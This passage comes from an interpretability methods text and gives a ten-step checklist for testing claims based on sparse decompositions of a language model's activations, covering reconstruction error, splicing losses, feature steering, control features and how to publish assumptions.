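Judging each claim separately is the most convincing approach for findings about a model, because the same residual can be harmless to one claim and invalidate another. Researchers could still set fixed limits for each claim before intervening, such as how much influence the main route must carry or how large a residual to accept. Otherwise they could adjust the standard to fit the result, since they also choose the steering strength and the range of layers.

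### A checklist

Someone handed a decomposition could work through these steps in order, and narrow the claim whenever one of them fails:

1. Write down the claim, including the model, the kind of text, and whether it concerns a contribution, a main route or the absence of other causes. Decide whether it is about what the activations contain or how the model computes its answer.
2. Check L0, the dictionary size and any skip connection, to rule out a near-copy of the activations or a lookup table.
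3. Measure FVU on text like the text in the claim, without special tokens. Compare it only with decompositions measured in the same way at a similar L0.
4. Splice in the reconstruction and record the clean, spliced and ablated losses and the KL divergence. If the claim involves several layers, replace them together as well as separately.
5. Examine the errors on the tokens that matter to the claim. If the claim is that something is absent, go no further unless the errors there are small.
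6. Decide what result would count against the claim. Choose the steering strengths and layer range in advance, and label and group the features before measuring any effects, as Lindsey and colleagues did.
7. Change the features in the original model. Judge the result by the output and the knock-on effects, since direct effects on later features are bound to appear. Repeat the experiment with matched control features, and where possible swap in a feature that should produce a specific different answer.
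8. For a main route, block its strongest rivals too, and work out how much influence the errors could hide. For a claim that nothing else was involved, also replace the errors with their averages and look for inactive features and attention effects.
9. For a claim about many prompts, test new prompts, including some on which the mechanism shouldn't operate.
10. Publish the assumptions with the result, and state which weaker claim would survive if each of them turned out to be false.
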